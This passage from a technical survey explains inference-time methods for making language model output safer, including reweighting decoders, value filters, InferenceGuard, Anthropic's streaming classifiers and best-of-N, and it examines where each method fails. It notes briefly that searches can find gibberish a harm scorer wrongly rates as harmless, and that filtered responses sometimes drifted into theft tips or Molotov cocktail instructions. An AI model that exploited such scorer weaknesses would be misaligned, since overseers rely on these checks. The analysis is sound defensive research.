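An alternative is to use Bayes' rule, by which the probability of the next token z, given that the response ends up safe, is proportional to p(z) × V(z). If V is exact, applying this rule at every step gives the base model's distribution with the unsafe responses removed and the safe ones in their original proportions. Token B can keep a probability of 18% because later steps will avoid the 40% of its continuations that are unsafe. The divergence over whole responses is −log 0.8175, or 0.20, which is the smallest possible for removing all the unsafe text. The tilt produces nearly as much divergence on this single token and still lets some unsafe text through. Even at the last token, where V is either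 0 or 1, the tilt reduces the probability of an unsafe option relative to a safe one by a factor of only exp(5), or 148.

The tilt penalises token B heavily because its objective covers only the next token, with the rest of the response left to the unaided base model. Applied to whole responses, with a value of 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, the same objective multiplies the probability of every safe response by exp(κ). The factor for a next token is then the average over its continuations, 1 − V + V × exp(κ). With κ = 5 this gives 0.812, 0.184 and 0.003, almost exactly the last column of the table. The heavy penalty on middling tokens is therefore a side effect of optimising token by token. Mudgal and colleagues note that their token-level problem is more restrictive than the problem for whole responses.

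Multiplying by V is the same as tilting with score log V and strength 1, so one formula covers both rules. The exact value requires a sum over every possible continuation, so each method below replaces it with a quantity that is feasible to compute.

### Early sources of the score

PPLM, introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), steers a language model with the gradient of a small classifier. The classifier can be a list of words or a single layer with 100,000 times fewer parameters than the language model. As described in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020), which applies the method to chatbots, PPLM shifts the model's stored activations before each token along the sum of two gradients. One raises the classifier's probability for the desired attribute, and the other keeps the text likely under the unmodified model. These correspond to the value and the divergence in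 the objective above, but PPLM never calculates a factor for each token.

The repeated gradient calculations make PPLM slow. According to Yidou-Weng and colleagues, it takes 40 times as long as the base model to generate text. When Liu and colleagues used it to make text more positive, it also produced a few extremely garbled outputs, which raised its average perplexity to 142, compared with 29 for GPT-2.

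GeDi (2020) and FUDGE (2021) both use Bayes' rule. FUDGE trains a classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute, which directly estimates V. GeDi trains a language model that can write in a toxic or a non-toxic mode, and compares a text's probability under each mode to calculate the probability that the text is toxic. It does this for all possible next tokens at once. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GeDi lowered toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.217 but raised perplexity from 25 to 60.

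The two additional language models in DExperts are an expert, which imitates harmless comments, and an anti-expert, which imitates toxic ones. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new distribution is

softmax( z + α(z⁺ − z⁻) ),

where softmax means exponentiating and normalising. This is the same as multiplying p by (p⁺/p⁻)^α, so DExperts is a tilt whose score is log(p⁺/p⁻) and whose strength is α. Liu and colleagues set α to 2. If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the anti-expert gives it 0.04, the factor is (1/4)², or 1/16. By Bayes' rule, p⁺/p⁻ is also the factor by which the token changes the odds that a comment is harmless. DExperts thus relies on how people's comments tend to continue, which may differ from how the base model would continue.

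Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that none had. Generating text from the expert alone hardly helped, with a toxicity probability of 0.464, compared with 0.128 for the full method. Using only the anti-expert gave 0.191, but perplexity was 52, against 32 with both models. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the contrast between the two models. Training on only about 650 toxic comments was enough to match GeDi. The method also cut toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111 on a version of GPT-3 for which OpenAI revealed only the 100 most probable tokens at each step.

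Controlled Decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, learns the value function itself. They tried two ways of training it. The first samples complete responses from the base model, scores them, and trains the value function to predict the final score from each unfinished version of the text. The individual targets are noisy, but their average is the true value. The second trains the value function to satisfy an equation that holds for the true value: the value of an unfinished text is the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. This method can also learn from texts that the base model did not write.

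In their experiments, tilting gave a better trade-off between response length and KL divergence than the retraining methods they compared when the goal was simply to write longer responses. It brought little improvement when the goal was to be helpful and harmless, where the value functions were weak. Given two complete responses, they scored the one people preferred higher only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the scoring model that had supplied their training targets and 50% for guessing.

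The same value functions worked better when used to choose among blocks of several tokens sampled from the base model, and blocks of 32 tokens worked better than shorter ones. This is probably because one token seldom changes the expected reward of a whole response by much, so errors in the estimates can be larger than the real differences between candidates. Even the block method did not match best-of-N on helpfulness and harmlessness.

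### Calculating the future with a simpler model

More recent work tries to calculate the value instead of training a network to estimate it. For this calculation only, *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) replaces the language model with a hidden Markov model. At each step, this model moves to a new hidden state with probabilities that depend only on the current state, then produces a token with probabilities that depend only on the new state. It writes much worse text than a language model, but one can sum over all its possible continuations exactly.

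The sum also requires a simple toxicity classifier. TRACE gives every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1, and takes the product of the weights as the probability that the text is non-toxic. Let B_k(s) be the probability that the next k tokens are non-toxic when the model is in state s, and let w(s) be the average weight of the tokens produced in state s. Then B₀ is 1, and

B_k(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × w(s′) × B_{k−1}(s′),

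where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

In a simple example, a model has a calm state with an average weight of 1 and a hostile state with an average weight of 0.8. From the calm state, it stays calm with probability 0.9, and from the hostile state, it becomes calm with probability 0.5. With one token remaining, B₁ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 from calm and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90 from hostile. With two remaining, B₂ is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.954 from calm and 0.85 from hostile. A candidate token that leaves the model in the hostile state with probability 0.8 therefore has a future value of 0.2 × 0.954 + 0.8 × 0.85 ≈ 0.871. TRACE multiplies this value by the weights of that token and the earlier ones.

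TRACE's actual hidden Markov model has 4,096 states. For a 20-token continuation, the table of B has about 82,000 entries. These don't depend on the prompt, so TRACE calculates them once and reuses them for every text. Generation takes about 10% longer than with the base model alone, whereas GeDi and DExperts take two to three times as long. Preparing TRACE for GPT-2 Large took about 20 hours on one GPU, mostly to sample the 10 million texts used to train the hidden Markov model. A classifier for a new attribute then takes about ten seconds to train.

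TRACE also multiplies the log-odds of the estimated value by a strength setting, b, before applying Bayes' rule. Without any other adjustment, setting b above 1 moves values below one half towards 0 and values above one half towards 1. This suppresses token C further without cutting token B as heavily as a larger κ does. Raising b from 1 to 1.8 steadily lowered toxicity and raised perplexity.

A weakness of this design is that the hidden state must hold all the information the model keeps about the text so far. Yidou-Weng and colleagues prove that the information passing from the earlier text to the continuation cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of states, which is 12 bits for 4,096 states. In practice the hidden Markov model used even less. Words such as "season" should be more likely after "they fired the coach after just one" than after "they fired the employee after just one",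 but the model's predictions were almost the same.

LTLA therefore uses the language model to encode the earlier text. One additional layer converts the language model's activations into probabilities for the hidden states, and the hidden Markov model uses these to make predictions about the future text, with the same kind of reusable table. To evaluate the candidate tokens, LTLA moves the hidden Markov model forward one step, which avoids running the language model on every candidate. LTLA lowered the hidden Markov model's perplexity on continuations by 10 to 15%, and by 60% on the next token alone. The limit of 12 bits still applies, but those bits are chosen with better information about the earlier text.

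The following results are for GPT-2 Large with the standard 10,000 harmless prompts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a retraining method included for comparison. The diversity score counts distinct word pairs.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.59 | 0.76 |
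| TRACE | 0.187 | 0.026 | 27.51 | 0.87 |
| TRACE, stronger setting | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 | 0.85 |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.81 | 0.85 |

TRACE matches the retrained model on toxicity and keeps the variety of the base model's text, which retraining reduced. Most of the benefit comes from looking ahead at all. LTLA improves on the stronger version of TRACE by only 0.011 in expected maximum toxicity. The LTLA paper appears to reuse the earlier figures for GPT-2 and TRACE, so a change in Perspective API between the two studies could explain part of that difference.

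TRACE also learned its token weights from Perspective scores, so the improvement partly reflects agreement with that scorer. In a separate check on Gemma-2B, a newer Google model, GPT-4o mini rated the continuations 4.39 out of 5 for non-toxicity without TRACE and 4.69 with it. The fluency rating barely changed, from 3.76 to 3.72.

LTLA reduced fluency more when Yidou-Weng and colleagues used it on a model that writes captions for hateful memes. Maximum toxicity fell from 0.249 to 0.188, but perplexity rose from 2.36 to 3.56. Instructing the model to avoid toxic language, without LTLA, gave a maximum toxicity of 0.224 and a perplexity of 2.46.

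### Contrasting a model's own layers

*DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses no additional model. A language model normally calculates next-token probabilities only from its last layer's activations, but the same calculation also works on the activations of earlier layers. DSCD compares the resulting distributions and reduces the probability of tokens that are more probable in layers associated with toxic text.

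It begins by finding a "toxic" layer, the one whose activations differ most between a safe and an unsafe response to the same request. For each new token it then finds a "safety" layer, whose distribution is furthest from that of the toxic layer, and a "hallucination" layer, whose distribution is furthest from the model's normal output. With q_T, q_S and q_H for these three distributions, DSCD calculates

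q_B = q_H − q_S + q_T

and makes the new probability of each token proportional to p/q_B. This is a tilt with the score −log q_B and a strength of 1. As printed, the formula can make q_B negative, and a negative number has no logarithm, so working code must handle some cases differently.

Dividing by q_B can change the order of tokens. If one token has p = 0.5 and q_B = 0.5, and another has p = 0.1 and q_B = 0.02, the second becomes five times as likely as the first. To exclude nonsense, DSCD keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the most likely token.

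Finding the toxic layer in this way requires an example of a safe and an unsafe response for each request, which a deployed system would not have. A faster version uses the same toxic layer every time, such as the 28th of 32 in Llama-2-7b-chat. Dong and colleagues tested it on SafeEdit, a collection of harmful requests disguised to get round safety training. According to a small classifier, the share of safe responses rose from 57.5% to 62.1% for Llama-2-7b-chat and from 42.1% to 56.3% for Qwen2-7b-instruct. When GPT-4o judged the responses, the share rose only from 42.9% to 44.5% for Llama and from 36.7% to 42.0% for Qwen. Dong and colleagues consider the small classifier inaccurate because it reacts to particular words rather than meaning, so part of the larger gain may come from avoiding those words. Many of the GPT-4o percentages are multiples of 1/49, which suggests about 50 responses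 for each type of request. With so few responses, Llama's gain of 1.6 points could easily be chance.

Results on other collections varied by model. On DangerousQA, the share of responses that the small classifier rated safe rose from 41% to 62% for a version of Llama 2 without safety training, but fell from 62% to 46% for Mistral-7b. The assumption that layers divide into toxic and safe ones may suit some models better than others. Dong and colleagues report that DSCD increases generation time by only about 2% on average, although the increase was 16% for Qwen2.

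### How reweighting goes wrong

All these methods can fail when the score for an unfinished text is wrong, and can make a toxic token more likely than it was without intervention. Suppose a classifier gives the toxic token C a value of 0.95 instead of 0.05. The tilt with κ = 5 then raises C's probability from 0.05 to 0.063, because the tilt still penalises token B.

TRACE's classifier ignores word order and context, so it penalises "idiot" equally in an insult and in "nobody should call him an idiot", and it can miss a threat made of ordinary words. When Weng and colleagues tested how well it reproduced Perspective's scores, its cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error) was 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural network. They argue that calculating the expected toxicity of future text exactly can make up for a crude classifier. Their toxicity results support this, at least when toxicity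 is scored by Perspective, which also tends to react to individual words.

Another problem with learned value functions is that steering produces text unlike the text they were trained on. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined this with a model that summarises Reddit posts. Three earlier methods improved the summaries at first, but their scores began to fall once the divergence from the base model exceeded 0.4. The paper's method generates new text with the current value function, scores it, and trains the value function again on the results. After two rounds, its average score at a divergence of 0.8 was about 3.5, while the other methods stayed below 3.2. Each round requires more training of the value function, but the language model remains unchanged.

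The same researchers found that training on bad examples helps. For a version of Llama 3 without safety training, a value function trained on the safer model's responses raised the share of safe answers to disguised harmful requests from 65% to 81%. One trained on the unsafe model's own responses raised it to 86%. They suggest this is because the unsafe model's responses are more varied. The test used only 200 requests, and the method selected blocks of text instead of reweighting tokens, but a value function for the tilt presumably also needs harmful text in its training data.

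The exponential also magnifies small errors. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if no estimate of V is off by more than η, the tilted distribution can differ from the correct one by at most tanh(κη/2) in total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens. For errors of up to 0.1, this limit is 0.24 with κ = 5 and 0.76 with κ = 20. In the three-token example, underrating A by 0.1 and overrating B by 0.1 raises B's probability from 0.058 to 0.144. This is less than the worst case, but the model repeats the step for every token. Increasing κ to suppress rare toxic tokens also increases the effect of errors in every other estimate. A hard filter avoids most of this because an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold.

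Errors also change text that was already safe. If all candidates had the same value, the tilt would leave the base model's distribution unchanged, but estimated values are never exactly equal. When the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they add a divergence of κ²σ²/2 per token. With κ = 5 and σ = 0.05, this is 0.031 per token, or 6.2 over a 200-token answer, which is more than the 4.6 needed to remove 99% of all responses. None of this divergence makes the text safer. Einbinder and colleagues object that tilting methods do not limit how often they alter responses that were already safe.

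The results for LTLA suggest that changes to harmless text are common. For a quarter of the prompts, at least one of GPT-2's 25 continuations was toxic, so probably only a few per cent of all its continuations were. Removing those could hardly raise average perplexity by 17%, so most of the rise must come from changes to harmless text. These changes need not be damaging. In a test with continuations of 1,000 tokens, LTLA lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.369 to 0.156 while perplexity stayed almost the same, at 13.65 against 13.74. TRACE also had little effect on how much GPT-2 wrote about at least one sensitive subject, politics. On a classifier's scale from 0 to 1, the political content of its continuations averaged 0.169 before detoxification and 0.168 after.

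## Blocking tokens that lead to unsafe text

The tilt lowers the probability of risky tokens but never to zero, and it also changes the balance between tokens that are reasonably safe. Value-filtered decoding, which Einbinder and colleagues published in May 2026, is a hard filter. It removes every token whose value V is below a threshold c and leaves the others in their original proportions:

p_c(z) = p(z) / Z_c if V(z) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise,

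where Z_c is the base model's total probability for the tokens that pass. No other distribution that avoids the tokens below c is closer to the base model in KL divergence. For any such distribution q,

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_c) − log Z_c.

The last term is the same for every q, and the first is zero only when q equals p_c.

Here are the three tokens from the preceding section, with c = 0.3. The last column shows a weaker tilt that moves the distribution about as far as the filter does.

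| | Base model | Filter, c = 0.3 | Tilt, κ = 5 | Tilt, κ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A (V = 0.95) | 0.70 | 0.737 | 0.941 | 0.830 |
| Token B (V = 0.60) | 0.25 | 0.263 | 0.058 | 0.158 |
| Token C (V = 0.05) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| Expected value | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

At equal divergence, the tilt achieves a higher expected value than the filter because it is the distribution that maximizes expected value for a given divergence. But it still gives token C a 1.2% probability, and it raises the odds of A over B from 2.8 to 5.3. The filter doesn't change those odds, and it leaves the whole distribution unchanged when every candidate passes.

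The filter gives the closest distribution only for one token at a time. In this example, removing all unsafe text from whole responses requires a divergence of at least 0.20. If one more token determined whether each response was safe, the filter would produce a divergence of 0.22, because it keeps B at its full share and must then remove the 40% of B's continuations that are unsafe.

The software samples a token from the base model and estimates its value. If the token fails, the software samples up to 39 more and takes the first that passes, or the one with the highest value if none does. If every token in a response passes on the first try, the response is exactly what the base model would have produced.

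### Safety when V is exact

The first of three theoretical results is that filtering never makes the base model less safe. The value of an unfinished text is the average value of its possible next tokens. If that value is at least c, every token the filter deletes is below the average, so deleting them raises the average. Applying this argument from the last token back to the first proves the result for whole responses.

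When the same average is at least c, at least one token has a value of at least c, so the filter leaves at least one token available. The filter can block every token only at the first step, on prompts that the base model answers safely with a probability below c.

Einbinder and colleagues also prove that a filtered response is safe with a probability of at least c. Both results are much weaker than they could be if V is exact. A complete response has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, so any threshold above zero, even c = 0.01, blocks every token that would complete an unsafe response. Higher thresholds are useful because real values are estimates, and the estimate for an unsafe response may be well above 0.01.

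### How many safe responses the filter disturbs

The second result limits unnecessary interventions, meaning changes to responses that would have been safe anyway. Let p₀ be the probability that the base model answers a given prompt safely, which is V before the first token. The share of safe responses that the filter disturbs is at most

c/(1−c) × the average of (1−p₀)/p₀ over safe cases.

If p₀ is 0.95 for every prompt and c is 0.3, the limit is 0.429 × 0.0526, or 2.3%.

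The proof follows a ratio S, the probability of the text so far among unsafe responses divided by its probability among safe ones. By Bayes' rule,

S = (1−V)/V × p₀/(1−p₀),

so S starts at 1 and grows as V falls. Among safe responses, the average of S after the next token equals its present value. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, and the usual comparison is a gambler's money in a fair game. In the three-token example, S becomes 0.24 after A, 3.0 after B and 85 after C. Safe responses begin with these tokens with probabilities of 0.813, 0.183 and 0.003, and the average of S is 1.

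By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with one coin in a fair game and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in m chance of ever holding m coins. With p₀ = 0.95, V can fall below 0.3 only if S exceeds (0.7/0.3) × (0.95/0.05), or 44.3. That happens in at most 1 in 44.3 safe responses, the 2.3% above.

Counting also gives the bound. Suppose the base model produces 1,000 responses, 950 of them safe, and the filter stops each one when its value first drops below 0.3. By the definition of V, fewer than 30% of the stopped responses would have ended safely, so there are fewer than three safe ones for every seven unsafe ones. Since only 50 responses are unsafe, the filter disturbs at most 21 of the 950 safe ones. The average in the formula is therefore the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of safe ones. The bound is low when the model is rarely unsafe, but it becomes useless as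 unsafe responses become common. If half the responses were unsafe, c = 0.5 would give a limit of 100%.

This guarantee limits false alarms, so it is "risk-aware" in the sense that concerns a detector's errors. V is the probability of a safe ending and does not measure how bad an unsafe one would be, so the filter does not control the tail of the harm score.

### Errors near the threshold

The third result is that if no estimate of V is off by more than η, only tokens whose true value is within η of c can be wrongly blocked or allowed. In the example with c = 0.3 and errors of up to 0.1, no token's true value is within 0.1 of c, so the errors don't change the filtered distribution. The same errors could change the tilted distribution with κ = 5 by up to 0.09 in total variation distance.

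The advantage depends on how close the tokens' values are to the threshold. With c = 0.55, an error of 0.1 could make the filter wrongly exclude token B. The filtered distribution would then be off by 0.26, about three times the tilt's worst case. The filter is vulnerable when a token with a large share of the probability is near the threshold, a weakness the tilt doesn't have.

Einbinder and colleagues also prove that, for one artificial pattern of errors and under an additional condition, the filter's tokens have a higher true value on average than the tilt's. The comparison favours the filter because they set the tilt so that the average estimated value equals c, while the filter requires every token's estimated value to reach c.

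Their experiment with noisy estimates has the same problem. The filter produced more harmless responses than the tilt in 14 of 15 comparisons, but it was already ahead on all three datasets before they added any noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter's share of harmless responses fell from 93.5% to 87.5% under the strongest noise, while the tilt's stayed at 79.5%. The tilt's strength here was only 0.2, which raises the probability of a certainly safe token relative to a certainly unsafe one by just 22%, so noise could hardly affect it. The experiment therefore does not establish that noise harms the filter less than the tilt.

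### Calibrating the threshold

The bound on unnecessary interventions is guaranteed only for the true V, because the expected next value of an estimate may differ from its current value. A probe that rated every text 0.3 too low would also push many safe responses below the threshold. The probes in these experiments separated safe from unsafe responses well, but their predicted probabilities differed from the observed ones by 0.13 to 0.20 on average, which is enough to matter.

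Conformal calibration chooses the threshold c from examples, without assuming anything about how accurate the estimates are. It takes safe responses from the base model and records the lowest estimated value each one reaches during generation. The filter would interfere with a response exactly when this minimum is below c, so the method sets c to leave only a small share of the minima below it.

Suppose there are 99 safe responses and the target α is 0.05, so the filter may disturb at most 5% of safe responses. The procedure sets c to the fifth-lowest of their minimums. A new safe response of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that its minimum falls below c is at most 5 in 100.

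The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, and it assumes that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts. It does not limit how much unsafe text remains. A probe that gave random numbers would meet the same target, but only with c so low that the filter removed little unsafe text. Better estimates allow a higher c for the same α.

### Tests of the filter

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B, with prompts from three public safety datasets: HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. The probe was a three-layer network that took the model's activations as input. They trained it on 5,000 prompts, with 16 or 24 sampled responses to each, and calibrated c on the safe responses to another 1,000 prompts. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to label responses as safe or unsafe.

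The next table gives the share of responses that were identical to the base model's and the share that the judge rated harmless. The harmlessness figures have standard errors of about two percentage points.

| Target α | HH-RLHF: unchanged | HH-RLHF: harmless | BeaverTails: unchanged | BeaverTails: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 84% | 100% | 86% |
| 0.05 | 83% | 83% | 85% | 86.5% |
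| 0.25 | 64% | 89.5% | 69% | 85.5% |
| 0.45 | 44% | 93.5% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.65 | 31% | 96% | 31% | 92.5% |
| 0.85 | 13% | 96% | 15% | 95% |

The false-alarm rate closely followed α, as the theory predicts. But at α = 0.05, the only setting in the table that most people would consider strict, the filter did not measurably improve safety. Cutting the share of harmful responses on HH-RLHF from 16% to 6.5% meant changing more than half of all responses.

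At α = 0.05, the filter apparently detects most unsafe responses but fails to make most of them safe. If it disturbed 5% of the safe responses and left 83 to 85% of all responses unchanged, it must have altered roughly three quarters of the unsafe ones. A low threshold blocks the worst next token but accepts one that is only slightly better, so the response can continue in the same direction. With an exact V, the filter would catch such a response before it ended.

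The paper's sample responses include successes and failures. When asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the base model began politely, then advised planning ahead and learning the law to avoid getting caught. With α = 0.05, the filtered response had the same opening but continued with advice on appraising and collecting jewellery. In another case, the base model declined to explain Molotov cocktails, while the filtered response opened the same way and then began to describe how to make one. The first theoretical result does not rule out such failures, since it concerns average safety and assumes an exact V.

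The researchers compared the filter with three other token-level methods, ARGS, CARDS and Controlled Decoding, and gave all four the same estimates of V. The filter's responses were much more similar to the base model's than the other methods' were. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was comparable or somewhat better, except on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it had no advantage.

The other methods left no response unchanged, but that figure exaggerates the difference. Controlled Decoding chooses each token at random, so even if it barely changed the token probabilities, it would probably produce a different text each time, as the base model does when sampled twice. A second sample from the base model would have been a useful comparison.

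The same judge labelled the probe's training data and scored the final responses, so the gains in the table partly measure agreement with that judge. The researchers agreed with the judge on 256 of 280 examples, after revising its instructions to improve agreement. The instructions also require it to label any response with an explicit slur as unsafe, even if the response mentions the slur only to condemn it.

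Filtering slows generation moderately. On HH-RLHF, speed fell from 69 tokens per second at α = 0.05 to 45 at α = 0.85. At the highest setting, about 68% of responses apparently included at least one step where all 40 candidates fell below the threshold and the software had to accept one anyway.

### InferenceGuard and the safety budget

A filter on V checks each token against the same threshold, whatever came before it. InferenceGuard instead tracks the harm a response has already done. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) treats generation as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choices under a limit. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token. A task cost measures how poorly the response does its task, and a safety cost measures harm. The aim is to minimise the task cost while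 keeping the total safety cost within a budget d.

An ordinary constraint on the expected safety cost would allow half the responses to cost nothing and the other half to cost twice the budget. To limit every response, Ji and colleagues add the remaining budget r to the state. It starts at d, and after each step

new r = (r − safety cost of the step) / γ,

where γ is a discount factor just below 1. With a budget of 10 and γ close to 1, a passage that costs 4 leaves 6, and another that costs 5 leaves 1. A further cost of 3 would overdraw the account. Any response that uses up its budget receives an infinite task cost, or a very large one in practice.

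If responses with an infinite cost had any positive probability, the expected cost would also be infinite. An optimal policy with a finite expected cost therefore stays within the budget with probability 1, which is what "almost surely safe" means. This is the extreme case of limiting the tail of the harm score, since it limits the worst response instead of an average over the worst few per cent.

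The safety cost comes from a model trained to score harmfulness, so a harmful response counts as safe under the theorem if that model scores it as harmless. The theorem also assumes that an optimal policy with finite cost exists, but the software only searches for one. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens, keeps the best quarter and repeats. A separate network, the critic, predicts whether an unfinished response will stay within budget. If no continuation looks safe, the software tries again and avoids the tokens that failed.

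The tests used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and a budget of 10. Alpaca-7B has no safety training, while Beaver-7B-v3 does.

| Model and method | Within budget | Average safety cost | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B alone | 29.47% | 1.33 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B, InferenceGuard | 91.04% | −1.01 | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 alone | 75.89% | −2.89 | 1.2 |
| Beaver-7B-v3, best of 100 with a fixed penalty | 85.7% | −3.63 | 40 |
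| Beaver-7B-v3, InferenceGuard | 100% | −2.94 | 39 |

The average cost is misleading in the Beaver results. InferenceGuard barely changed it but left no responses over budget. Best-of-N with a fixed penalty on harm lowered the average much further, yet 14% of its responses were still over budget.

However, the same cost model guided the search and scored the results, and a search through hundreds of candidates tends to find texts whose harm the model underestimates. One of the comparison methods kept 98.4% of Beaver's responses within budget by producing near-gibberish, which the cost model evidently scored as harmless. InferenceGuard's responses can also be clumsy, such as an Alpaca refusal containing the words "this type conversation might have dangerous implications towards reality".

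The negative averages in the table also conflict with the theory, which assumes that safety costs are never negative. Under that assumption, a response cannot regain budget it has used. Unless the software ignores negative scores, harmless text could add to the budget and allow harmful text later in the same response.

InferenceGuard takes 30 to 65 times as long as the base model to generate text, which is too slow for most chatbots. A simpler method, choosing the best of 200 complete responses under the same budget rule, came close to InferenceGuard with Beaver. It kept 97.76% of responses within budget, though it took 58 seconds. With Alpaca, it kept only 60% within budget.

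### Classifiers that stop a response

Deployed systems often use a method that needs less computation, in which a classifier checks the response as the model generates it and stops generation if the text looks harmful. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses such classifiers against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower target than toxic text.

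The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had one classifier for the prompt and one for the response. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, the second classifier scored the response token by token and halted generation as soon as the score crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, reports that this version used 23.7% more computation and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier page, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the rise in refusals as not statistically significant.

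The newer version starts with a probe on Claude's activations, which needs very little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that combines a probe with a larger classifier. Anthropic estimates the additional computation at about 1% and reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

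Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the 0.05% more precisely as the share of traffic that the system flagged in a shadow deployment, a trial on real traffic in which the flags normally have no effect on users. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, in which case the false-alarm rate is lower. Judging each response together with its prompt had made the classifiers use about 50% more compute than the first version, and the final system uses a fortieth of that larger amount. This agrees with Anthropic's estimate, since 23.7% × 1.5 / 40 is about 0.9%. An intermediate version sent only about 10% of traffic to its second stage, but 77% of its compute still went to the first stage, a small language model that the probe later replaced.

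The refusal rate of 0.05% is not directly comparable to the 5% at which value-filtered decoding achieved nothing, because the two systems face very different traffic. The counting argument above also applies to a classifier that stops responses. If one response in 1,000 were unsafe, stopping whenever an exact V fell below 0.3 would disturb at most 0.043% of the safe ones. In the datasets that Einbinder and colleagues used, between 14% and 24% of the base model's responses were unsafe, so the same rule could disturb a hundred times that share.

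Particular users can also face a high refusal rate even when the average over all traffic is low. For the first version, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false alarms on 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but on 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms at the same level of protection, which suggests that the smaller ones were not good enough at chemistry to recognise harmless questions.

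## Optimising the worst outcomes instead of the average

Best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N complete responses, makes the worst outcomes much rarer. It returns a response from the worst 5% only if all N samples fall in that 5%. Sampling two responses therefore reduces the chance of this from 5% to 0.25%, and sampling four reduces it to about six in a million.

The KL divergence depends only on N. Rank the base model's responses from worst to best and let u be a response's position, from 0 to 1. The best of N samples has density Nuᴺ⁻¹ at position u, so

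KL = ∫₀¹ Nuᴺ⁻¹ × log(Nuᴺ⁻¹) du = log N − (N−1)/N.

This is 0.19 for two samples, 1.20 for eight and 3.6 for 100. The formula is exact if no two responses have the same score, and an upper limit if some do.

Removing the worst 5% requires a divergence of only 0.051, so most of the 0.19 comes from favouring some acceptable responses over others. With eight samples, a response of median quality becomes 94% less likely. A scorer that only separated acceptable from unacceptable responses would avoid this. If the software broke ties at random, two samples would still leave 0.25% of responses bad, but at a divergence of 0.04.

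### Over-optimising a scorer

A larger N also makes it more likely that the selected response is one the scorer has overrated. Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the scorer measures it exactly for 99% of responses but gives a perfect score to the other 1%, which are worthless.

| N | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
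| 25 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.36 |

True quality peaks at nine or ten samples, while the score keeps rising. The near-gibberish that passed as harmless in the InferenceGuard tests is a real case of the same problem. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an established result that, as best-of-N selection becomes greedier, true quality can rise at first but then inevitably falls.

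Regularised best-of-N adds to each response's score a multiple of the response's average log-probability per token under the base model, on the assumption that text that fools the scorer is usually text the base model would rarely write. This does not protect against a fluent, probable response that the scorer overrates. A related method, Caution, trains a classifier to recognise odd responses, such as answers to a different question or answers with shuffled sentences, and subtracts the classifier's output from the score.

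HedgeTune limits N instead. It builds on Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random from a Poisson distribution with mean m, and it chooses m on a held-out set of examples. If a draw of zero counts as one, the returned response has density

m × exp(−m(1−u)) + exp(−m)

at position u. Apart from the last term, which is tiny unless m is small, this is a tilt of strength m that uses the response's rank as its score. The tilt gives the best possible average rank for its divergence, but a fixed N comes very close. At the divergence of best-of-8, the average rank rises only from 0.889 to 0.890. The randomness matters mainly because m, unlike N, need not be a whole number. The protection comes from keeping m low.

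Zou and colleagues compared these methods on open-ended questions. With 16 responses per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HedgeTune lowered the average score on the MT-Bench questions from 4.53 to 4.18, as expected, since it chooses from a random part of the pool. Yet human raters gave its responses 7.79 out of 10, compared with 7.56 for plain best-of-N, which suggests that plain best-of-N had over-optimised its scorer. These ratings have no margins of error. The result for regularised best-of-N (7.71) is weak evidence about stronger penalties, because the log-probability had a weight of only 0.02.

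### The CVaR tilt

Best-of-N raises the whole distribution of scores. To concentrate on the tail, one can look for the distribution p′ that minimises

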